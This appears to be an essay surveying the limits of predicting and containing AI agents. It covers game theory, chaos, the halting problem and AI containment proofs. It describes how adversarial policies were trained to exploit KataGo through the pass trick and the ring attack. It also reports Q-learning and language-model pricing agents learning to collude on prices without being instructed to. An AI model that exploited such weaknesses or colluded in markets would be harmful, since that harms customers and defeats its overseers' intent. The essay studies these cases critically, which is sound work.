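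*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* rebuilds the proof around world models, which agents use to predict their surroundings. It argues that more intelligent agents have better models, so an agent with a worse model cannot predict one with a better model. It also argues that it is implausible in practice for a less intelligent agent to make up for this with a simpler or faster model, because more intelligent agents will have faced more pressure to be fast and simple too.

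That answer may be right, but it turns the proof into a claim about what is likely. The argument also assumes that predicting an agent requires knowing as much about the world as the agent does. But someone who runs a copy of the agent can use all the knowledge in its weights without understanding any of it.

The essay also claims that prediction gets steadily harder as agents become more intelligent. This claim is more useful to a designer than a proof about superintelligence, because it applies to machines only slightly better than their predecessors. But it probably has exceptions. When a position has one best move, strong players may be easier to predict than weak ones, because they tend to agree on that move while weak players go wrong in many different ways. KataGo, for instance, largely agreed with AlphaGo about move 37.

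### What remains predictable about a superintelligence

*Unpredictability of AI* reprints a comment on Vinge by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was not at all sure that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. He expected it to start colonizing space in a sphere that grew at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such agents competed, he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior. His most general suggestion was to predict outcomes from the agents' values. An agent that can reshape the world will move it toward the state it values most. Since people will create these agents and can influence their values, anyone who knows which values the creators are likely to have can narrow down where the world may end up to a few possibilities.

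This is outcome prediction on the largest possible scale, and nobody has been able to test it. It also depends on the creators giving the agent the values they intend. If Samuel had reversed one sign, for example, his program would have become steadily better at losing its pieces.

Michael Nielsen, replying to the same idea from Vinge, proposed ruling out some possibilities instead of predicting which one will happen. The laws of physics rule some things out for every agent. *Unpredictability of AI* gives the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Exclusions like this are guarantees, but most of what people fear a machine might do is physically possible.

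Predicting outcomes without details also has some mathematical support. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these grids, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale behavior of some of them by ignoring the small-scale details. A designer would have to find out whether a given agent is like this.

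### Losing to a weak player

By 2022 the Go program KataGo was far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built programs that beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. Anyone applying Vingean uncertainty to those games would have predicted that KataGo would win.

They trained each program, which they called an adversary, in games against a fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position, but could not read its weights. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

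The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo chose moves directly from its network without simulating later ones. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo was using. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

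When the researchers trained a new adversary against the defended KataGo, it found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. More search helped KataGo, but with ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games, played without the rule about passing. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

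KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

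KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. Against a network from May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was now searching much more. It still used a slightly different form of the ring attack. Each gain had taken more computing power than before, so Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing power to be practical. These results cover networks up to May 2023, and later ones may do better or worse.

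The expectation that KataGo would win rested on its record against people and other programs, but those opponents had not steered it into the positions where it failed. Players, including professionals, had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness. Its record therefore justified confidence only against opponents similar to those it had already faced. *Unpredictability of AI* allows for this kind of surprise, noting that an agent that is less competent overall can still find strategies that people miss, because it searches where they do not.

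The proof that Chinook cannot lose at checkers does not have this weakness, because it covers every reply an opponent could make, however foolish. But Go has about 10^172 possible states, far too many for the method that solved checkers.

### What past behavior reveals about new surroundings

KataGo's record was a poor guide to positions it had rarely met. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can infer about an agent in new surroundings from watching it in old ones. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of what causes what, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every action in the old surroundings. The observer sees the agent's actions there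 and their results, but not its model.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. Types 1 and 4 have a particular level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for types 3 and 4, and treatment B works for types 1, 2 and 4. B therefore works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the AI prescribes B.

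Now suppose the AI has to treat people who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the level of types 1 and 4. The old data do not show how patients of types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to A or B at that level, so the AI's model could contain either answer. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the old data equally well and lead to opposite choices:

| Surroundings | A works for | B works for | The AI prescribes |
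|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, if the AI has the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, if the AI has the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer who has only the old data cannot tell which model the AI has, and so cannot say what it will prescribe.

Their first theorem states exactly when an observer can rule an action out after a change that fixes something at a known value. In the simplest case, where every result is a success or a failure and the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out action *d\** if and only if some other action *d* satisfies

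*P_d*(*z*, success) > *P_d\**(*z*, success) + 1 − *P_d\**(*z*)

where *z* is the fixed value and the probabilities come from the old surroundings. The left side is the worst case for *d*, in which it fails for everyone whose blood pressure the second drug changes. The right side is the best case for *d\**, in which it works for all of those people.

In the example, the second drug changes blood pressure for 60% of patients. At worst, B works only for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. At best, A works for type 4 and for everyone whose blood pressure changed, which is 20% + 60% = 80%, so the observer cannot rule out A. The observer cannot rule out B either, because A at worst works for 20% and B at best for 100%.

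The result would be different if the new surroundings were more like the old ones. Suppose 90% of patients already had that blood pressure level, and the old data showed B working at that level for 80% of all patients and A for 20%. Then B would work for at least 80% and A for at most 30%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not prescribe A.

Another of their theorems covers an agent that knows its surroundings have changed in some respect. If the observer knows nothing more about the change, no amount of earlier data can rule out any action. Data from several different surroundings narrow the range of possible behavior, as does information about the new patients. If the agent has its own goal and the observer does not know how that goal relates to the results in the data, past behavior places no limits on what the agent might do in new surroundings.

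An agent can be unpredictable in this way without being smarter than the observer. Anyone can do the arithmetic for the two treatments, and the observer fails to predict the AI only because its model is hidden. These limits do not apply in the same way to a designer who can inspect the program, or test a copy of it on simulated patients who take the second drug, because the designer has evidence beyond its past behavior.

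The theorems can also be too optimistic, because they assume that the agent is grounded. KataGo was not grounded in the ring positions, since it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% when it was about to lose. An observer who assumed that KataGo accurately predicted the results of its moves would have ruled out the moves that lost it the game. But where the assumptions hold and the observer can rule out a dangerous action, the designer has a guarantee that the agent will not take it.

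## Learning agents that play or trade against one another

KataGo's network stayed fixed while its adversary learned to beat it. If both had been learning, each would have faced an opponent that kept adapting to it. Game theorists and economists have studied this situation in very simple games, so any difficulty in predicting the players cannot come from the game's complexity.

### Learning rock, paper, scissors

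Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If both players pick at random, choosing each move a third of the time, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. Such a pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, and this game has only one.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, asked whether two players who learn from experience would end up there. Each player has a *mixed strategy*, meaning a probability for each of the three moves. Call the first player's probabilities *x* and the second player's *y*. The first player's probability of choosing move *i* changes at the rate

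*dx_i*/*dt* = *x_i* × [(*Ay*)*_i* − *xAy*]

where *A* is the table of the first player's payoffs, (*Ay*)*_i* is the average payoff of move *i* against the opponent's current strategy, and *xAy* is the player's average payoff over all three moves. The second player follows the same rule with a separate payoff table. Moves that do better than the player's average become more common, and the others become rarer. The equation describes a learner that adjusts in extremely small steps.

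In one simulation, the first player starts with rock at 50%, paper at 1% and scissors at 49%, and the second with rock at 50% and the other moves at 25% each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and, for now, a tie 0. For the first player, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns 0.25 and scissors loses 0.25, and the average across all its play is −0.12. Rock's probability therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, while paper's grows at only 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.0037. Paper is the best move, but the first player uses it so rarely that its probability rises slowly. The second player is adjusting too, so paper may no longer be the best move by the time the first player uses it often.

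The payoff for a tie matters a great deal. Sato and colleagues gave the first player an amount *ε* for each tie and took the same amount from the second, so one player's gain was always the other's loss. They compared the game to two broadcasters who must each schedule sports, news or drama without knowing the other's choice. If viewers think one company makes the better program in every category, that company gains when both schedule the same category.

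When *ε* is 0, the players' strategies move around the equilibrium in regular patterns without approaching it. When *ε* is not 0, some starting points still lead to regular motion, but others lead to *chaos*, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Every chaotic path has a regular one arbitrarily close to it.

### Why small errors ruin a long forecast

Researchers measure chaos with the *Lyapunov exponent*, which describes how quickly two nearly identical runs drift apart. If the runs start a tiny distance *d* apart and the largest exponent is *λ*, the gap grows on average like *d* × *e*^(*λt*) for as long as it stays small. A positive exponent means chaos. Sato and colleagues computed these values for different starting probabilities of paper, with rock still at 50% (values within numerical error of zero appear as 0):

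| First player's starting probability of paper | *ε* = 0 | *ε* = 0.25 | *ε* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an exponent of 0.049, an error grows tenfold about every 47 units of time. An observer who knows the starting strategies to within one part in a million will be wrong by about a tenth after about 235 units. Measuring the strategies a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only 141 units. When *ε* is 0.25, an observer who knows only that paper starts at 3 or 4% cannot tell whether the run will be chaotic.

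A designer who wrote both players can avoid this problem by running them again from the same starting numbers, as with Samuel's self-play. Chaos matters more to a designer who wrote only one player and has to estimate the other's strategy from its moves. A firm that releases an agent into a market is usually in this position.

The players' average payoffs are much easier to predict. Over a long run, each player earns the same on average as at the equilibrium, although individual rounds vary more. But this depends on the players having opposed interests. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes learners with strongly aligned interests who adjust in steps of fixed size. Chaos makes them persistently fail to coordinate, and they earn less on average than at equilibrium.

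Sato and colleagues also argue that regular learning would not last between clever players, because an opponent who could extrapolate even crudely could exploit any regular pattern in a player's strategy. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic, since neither outcome gives an opponent anything to exploit.

Learning can fail to settle in many games besides rock, paper, scissors. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) generated games with random payoffs and many possible actions. They found that the range of settings in which learning settles to a fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

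### Games that can run any program

Chaos limits how far ahead an observer can forecast. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, showed that in some games no general procedure can determine where the players will end up, even for a designer who knows the exact starting values. They used the same kind of learning rule, in the special case where both players have the same payoff table and start with the same strategy.

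Andrade and colleagues proved that learning in a suitable game can imitate any *Turing machine*, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Cardona and colleagues had earlier described a flow on a high-dimensional sphere that can carry out any computation. The flow moves a point along a path that encodes the steps of a program, much as a current carries a floating object. Andrade and colleagues embedded this flow in the learning equations of a game. The players' starting strategies encode a program and its input, and their strategies enter a particular region if and only if the program stops with a particular output.

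No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. So no procedure can determine, for every starting point and every region, whether play in this game will reach that region. The same limit applies to some questions about whether the players will ever approach an equilibrium. A designer may know the learning rule, the payoffs and the exact starting point and still have no general way to determine which states play will reach.

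However, the game in the proof is very large, with an upper bound of about 1.25 × 10^17 actions, though Andrade and colleagues say this is probably far more than necessary. The proof also assumes that learning is continuous, while real programs learn in steps. They showed that a stepwise version of the rule can imitate a program for any number of steps fixed in advance, if the learning steps are small enough. They could not show that it can do so indefinitely, because their bound on the error grows exponentially with time. They note that the question may be decidable for particular games and learning rules.

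### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

The players in these models adjust their strategies without trying to predict each other's next move. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games, even if both players are perfectly rational, at least one will never learn to predict the other.

Foster and Young use the game of matching pennies as their example. Players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins a prize from B if the coins match, and B wins one from A if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, both should choose heads half the time, and each can predict the other's probabilities. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with treats. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on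 who showed heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose A predicts that B will show tails, and therefore shows tails too. If B is also a good predictor, B will see this coming and show heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random. But a rational player does this only when both choices have exactly the same expected value. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B must be in a position where

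0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake)

where *u* is the value B places on each result. The left side is what B expects from heads and the right side is what B expects from tails. By any given round, only finitely many histories are possible, so B could have arrived at only finitely many predictions. If B's tastes come from a continuous range, the chance that they exactly satisfy one of these equations is zero.

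This simple argument covers players who care only about the current round. The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, under these conditions:

- Two players repeat a game with finitely many actions, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every Nash equilibrium of the game gives every action some probability.
- Before play begins, chance adds a small amount to each payoff. Each player knows how chance picks these amounts but sees only their own payoffs.
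- Both players are perfectly rational and value future payoffs less than present ones.
- Each player predicts the other only from the actions they have both observed.

If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the average squared error of its forecasts does not shrink to zero, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* states in its published abstract that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". The manuscript makes the stronger claim that they are substantially wrong in almost every round.

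Kalai and Lehrer had earlier proved that rational players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability to the strategy the other is actually using. This is consistent with Foster and Young's result because the condition almost never holds in the games they describe.

The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality. A player willing to give up a tiny amount of value could choose at random when the two options were nearly equal, and the argument about exact equality would not apply. The theorem also concerns what the players can predict, and Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still see regular averages. For example, if each player in matching pennies expects the opponent to repeat past frequencies and chooses the best response, the long-run frequencies of their choices approach the equilibrium.

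### An agent that tries to defeat predictions

Foster and Young's players defeat each other's predictions only because they want the prizes. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered an agent whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. The agent could be a person, but Scriven thought a computer could easily be programmed with the same motive.

Scriven's argument requires that the agent has at least two options, that it cares more about avoiding a correct prediction than about which option it picks, and that it has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows. If that information implies that the agent will turn left, the agent can work this out too and will turn right. The prediction is then false, so some of the information behind it must also be false. If all the information is true, it cannot imply any prediction of the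 agent's choice. Scriven concluded that some choices are unpredictable in principle, even if nothing random happens and the predictor knows everything about the agent.

The agent will defeat whatever prediction the predictor finally reaches. This holds even if the predictor works out what the agent will do and then predicts the opposite, because the agent can copy that step as well.

Lewis and Richardson raised a better objection in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They noticed that the argument needs both the predictor and the agent to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including how the agent will try to copy the predictor's work. To copy that work, the agent has to reproduce the predictor's analysis of the agent. Each side's calculation therefore gets longer when the other's does.

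Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can do a million steps of calculation before it has to choose, and that a predictor needs two million to work out its choice. The agent cannot copy the predictor's calculation in time, so the prediction succeeds. If the agent can do ten million steps, it can copy a calculation of two million, but the predictor now needs more than two million to finish. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that any pair of limits lets both sides finish. Unless we assume that such a pair exists, the predictor may have failed only because it needed a bigger computer.

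Giving the agent unlimited time to calculate does not fix the argument, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish, and the assumption would be true. The assumption could be false only if both calculated forever, which Lewis and Richardson did not accept as possible even in principle.

They did accept a weaker conclusion, that for any given predictor there is some agent it cannot predict. This still matters to a designer with limited resources. But the designer also sets the agent's limits, and could give it less computing power than the designer has or withhold the data used to predict it. Either constraint breaks Scriven's third condition. Removing a harmful option also prevents Scriven's agent from choosing it, as it did for the lever learner.

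### Two sellers who learn to keep prices high

Firms already use software to set prices, and several such programs may be learning in the same market. Economists worry that these programs could learn to *collude*, that is, to keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements between firms, so it may not cover programs that learn to do this without communicating.

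*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a simulated market with two sellers. In each period, both sellers simultaneously choose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. The competitive price is about 47% above cost, and the monopoly markup is about twice as large. Each seller's memory holds only the last pair of prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states.

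The sellers use *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a score for every action in every state. The score *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future profit from charging price *a* in state *s*, with later profits counting for less. After charging a price, the seller updates that one score:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [profit + *δ* × best score in the next state]

Here *α* sets how much weight new experience gets, and *δ* sets how much the seller values the next period relative to this one. In an example with invented scores, the old score is 6, the profit is 0.4 and the best score in the next state is also 6. If *α* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.95, the new score is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.4 + 5.7) = 6.015.

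The seller usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random to gain experience. The chance of a random choice in period *t* is *e*^(−*βt*), which falls from 100% toward zero over time. In the version the researchers studied most closely, *β* is 0.000004, so the chance is 67% after 100,000 periods and under 2% after a million.

Each seller has 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores to learn. A policy assigns one of 15 prices to each of 225 states, so there are 15^225, or about 4 × 10^264, possible policies. A designer can print out one policy but cannot examine every policy a seller might learn.

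### What the sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a *profit gain*, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of *α* and *β*, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. Collusion was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial.

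Punishment for price cuts kept the prices high. If one seller cut its price, the other lowered its own for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. A price cut raises profit at once but leads to a state in which the rival charges less. The Q-learning update includes the value of that next state, so a seller that has experienced enough price cuts can learn to give them low scores.

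The researchers tested this explanation by removing or weakening what it depends on. Sellers with no memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Lowering *δ* to 0.35, which made future punishment matter much less, reduced the profit gain from over 80% to 16%. Up to about 12 percentage points of the remaining 16% could come from the spacing of the 15 prices.

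Removing memory therefore makes collusion much harder, but it does not guarantee low prices. In an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning sellers chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Those with no memory and no concern for the future held back output even more than the others, which raises prices. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those sellers had failed to learn a good strategy, but customers would pay more either way. A price cap gives a firmer guarantee. The sellers in the 2020 experiment could not charge more than the highest of the 15 prices, whatever they learned.

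A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy under certain conditions, but no such general result exists when a rival is also learning, so Calvano and colleagues could verify "only ex post" whether the sellers' policies had stabilized. They treated a run as finished when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, and nearly all runs met this standard.

Once the policies are fixed and random choices have stopped, the two sellers together form a system with 225 states, so their prices must start repeating within 225 periods. Anyone with both policies can work out the whole pattern. In the 1,000 runs of the version studied most closely, 64% ended with constant prices, 24% with a cycle of two periods and 12% with a longer cycle. Both sellers ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of the runs, even though the programs were identical at the start.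 A designer who had seen these results could predict roughly how much profit the next pair would make, but not which prices they would charge.

### Is this too slow for real markets?

With *α* and *β* in the middle of their ranges, the sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. A real market would probably change long before then. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they chose programs that learn slowly and that the time scale remains an open issue, but they add that prices began to rise much earlier.

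Evidence from real firms is hard to interpret. Calvano and colleagues note that petrol stations, for example, have increasingly adopted pricing software, but firms seldom reveal how their software works. Collusion is also difficult to identify from prices alone, since high prices may have other causes.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) raises a second practical objection, that competitors may be able to exploit Q-learning sellers. In the 2020 experiment, the sellers' policies were close to the best response to each other once learning had finished, so there was little left to exploit. It is an open question whether a competitor could exploit them during the hundreds of thousands of periods they spent learning.

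Language models weaken the objection about speed, because they are already trained when a firm starts using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few sellers. According to the August 2026 version, the models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. After analyzing the models' behavior, the researchers suggested that concern about price wars was one cause. They found similar results in auctions.

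*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied language models acting as sellers that chose how much of several products to supply. The models divided the market between them, which also reduces competition. Both papers describe simulations, so they are better evidence of what such sellers can do than of how often it happens in real markets.

Fish and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to the wording of a model's instructions substantially affected how far prices rose. A firm can test different wordings in a simulated market before it uses one. But its rival's instructions also affect prices, and the firm normally cannot read them.

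## The halting problem applied to AI containment

Andrade and colleagues proved that some games are unpredictable by using the fact that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) used the same fact to argue that no program can reliably tell whether another machine will harm people. The journal version (2021) attracted a lot of press attention. The proof rules out a test that works for every possible program, but a designer only has to vouch for the one they build.

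### Programs that stop and programs that do not

A program that counts from 1 to 10 will stop. A program that starts at 1, keeps adding 2 and stops only when it reaches exactly 10 will run forever, because it visits only odd numbers. Anyone can see this by reading the programs. A third program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is only a few lines long, but proving whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

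Running a program can show that it stops, but only if it does stop, and the wait can be very long. Among all programs with a given number of internal states, a *busy beaver* is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues describe a record holder with five states that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and one with six states that takes more than 10^36,534 steps. Someone watching the six-state program run could not tell it from a program that never stops.

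The *halting problem* is to determine whether any given program will stop on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case, and the logician Alonzo Church proved it independently.

Suppose somebody has written a program *H* that always finishes and correctly reports whether any program, given any input, "stops" or "runs forever". A second programmer uses *H* to build a program called *Contrary*. *Contrary* takes the text of any program and runs *H* to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. *Contrary* then does the opposite, running forever if *H* reports "stops" and stopping if *H* reports "runs forever".

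When *Contrary* is run on its own text, it runs forever if *H* outputs that it stops, and stops if *H* outputs that it runs forever. *H* is wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare this to a library catalog that lists whether each book will have a sequel, and an author who promises to look up their own book and do the opposite.

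*Contrary* resembles Scriven's agent, but Lewis and Richardson's objection about running out of time does not apply, because *H* is supposed to finish on every input and *Contrary* has unlimited time and memory to run *H*.

Even a superintelligent checker could not solve the halting problem if Fox (2024) is right. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that no physical machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited memory and time could not. This includes quantum computers, which are faster at some tasks but which ordinary computers can simulate slowly. Fox presents the claim as well supported but impossible to prove.

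### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. He considered properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. He proved that, for any such property, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. For example, no procedure can tell in every case whether a program accepts exactly one password.

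The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. As *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* points out, a procedure can easily check whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Checking the text can help a designer because a fact about the text can guarantee something about the program's behavior. For example, the lever learner's designer can confirm by reading its program that it has no way to pull the third lever, even though no procedure can answer the same question about every program.

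Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to properties such as harming humans and being superintelligent. Fox disputes this with a formal theory of machine traits, in which one cannot in general use Rice's theorem to determine whether a machine has a given trait. Fox concludes that it is not necessarily impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral.

Harm can depend on more than outputs. Two braking programs for a car might give the same outputs, but if one takes a minute longer, only that one will cause a crash. However, the main containment proof does not use Rice's theorem, so it must be examined separately.

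### The containment proof

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives data *D* about the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. They assume that somebody has already stated precisely what counts as harm, so their result does not depend on the word being vague. They then define two functions:

- *Harm*(*R*, *D*) returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and "false" otherwise.
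- *Control*(*R*, *D*) blocks *R* if *Harm* returns "true", and otherwise lets it run.

*Control* is easy to write for anyone who has *Harm*. The proof shows that nobody can have *Harm*:

1. Suppose *Harm* exists, always finishes, and is right about every program and all data.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a program called *HaltHarm* that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, carries out an instruction called *HarmHumans*.
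3. Running *T* harms nobody, because *T* only calculates and has no contact with the outside world. So *HaltHarm* does harm if *T* stops on *I*, and otherwise does none.
4. *Harm* must therefore return "true" for *HaltHarm* if *T* stops on *I*, and "false" if it does not.
5. Anyone who had *Harm* could use it to solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so *Harm* cannot exist.

For example, *T* could be a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and *HarmHumans* could be pulling the harmful third lever. *Harm* would then have to determine whether the conjecture is true in order to determine whether the machine is dangerous.

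Unlike Yampolskiy's proof about superintelligence, this argument does not require the machine to be intelligent, since *HaltHarm* could be very short. To apply the result to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that *R* can imitate any other program, that *D* includes any input such a program could receive, and that the language *R* is written in contains *HarmHumans*. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem.

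The assumption could mean that *R* runs whatever program it finds in its data. The designer then already knows that *R* is unsafe, because some data will contain a program that does harm immediately, and the only undecidable question is which other data are dangerous. The assumption could also mean only that *R* is able to run any program, in which case what it runs depends on how it chooses.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes a similar point. It notes that a person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, but people choose what to work on for reasons. It adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

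Following CSER's suggestion would seriously constrain a designer. Melo and colleagues describe the most autonomous AI agents as able to write and run their own code, and the designer would have to remove or limit this ability. The proof's assumption also fails if the designer removes *HarmHumans*. This is easy when harm means pulling one lever, but much harder when the machine can send messages or move money, since the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on the circumstances.

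### Which checkers the proof rules out

The proof rules out a checker that always finishes, never passes a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. A checker can have any two of these properties. If programs can do harm only through certain instructions, as in the proof, simple examples are easy to find:

| What the checker does | Always finishes | Never passes a harmful program | Never rejects a harmless program |
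|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejects any program that contains a harmful instruction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs the program in isolation to see whether it reaches a harmful instruction | No | Yes | Yes |

The second checker is the most useful for safety. It rejects *HaltHarm* even when *T* never stops and the program would have been harmless. The designer loses the use of that program, but the rejection doesn't put anybody at risk.

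The designer can also prove that one chosen program is safe. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no method can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. It also cites an operating system that researchers have proved to be correctly implemented.

Alfonseca and colleagues narrowed their claim slightly between the two versions of the containment paper, from "containment" being impossible in 2016 to "total containment" being impossible in 2021. In the later version they also accept approximate solutions, with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But these errors need not be dangerous, since the designer can choose a checker that errs only by rejecting harmless programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude that results of this kind rule out 100% guarantees of security. Such results do rule out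 a test that classifies every program correctly, but not a proof that a particular program is secure.

A designer can make a containment checker usable by setting a time limit and blocking any program the checker has not cleared by then. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, overstates the problem when it quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as concluding that the containment algorithm is "unusable".

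### Would a restricted machine be useful?

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove programs correct if they restrict the programs and inputs enough, as in train scheduling. But they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people most want it to solve, such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. To solve these, they argue, it would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a programming language that can express any program.

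This is a judgment about usefulness, and the theorem does not support it. People can write programs in a general language that nobody can analyze, but they don't have to. A more serious difficulty is that even a proof covering every input a program might receive establishes only what the program will output. Whether ordering a million doses of a vaccine helps or harms people, for example, depends on facts outside the program.

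They also argue that checking a superintelligence would be harder in practice than identifying busy beavers. When they wrote, mathematicians had found the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024. However, finding a busy beaver requires understanding every machine of a given size, including the hardest to analyze, while a designer has to understand only one machine and can choose an easy one.

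Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs every day without proof of their safety, and that for practical purposes people are right to feel confident in them. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. KataGo's unexpected losses to much weaker players support this doubt.

### Machines built to halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) begin with the same impossibility result but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Since nobody can test arbitrary machines for alignment, they want designers to build machines whose structure guarantees it. They assume somebody has written a *judge*, a function that looks at a machine's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable.

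One way to guarantee that a machine has a desired property is to build it from parts already proved to have that property, combined only in ways that preserve it. There is no limit to the number of machines that can be built this way. For example, each layer of a simple neural network does a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so any finite stack of layers will finish its calculation.

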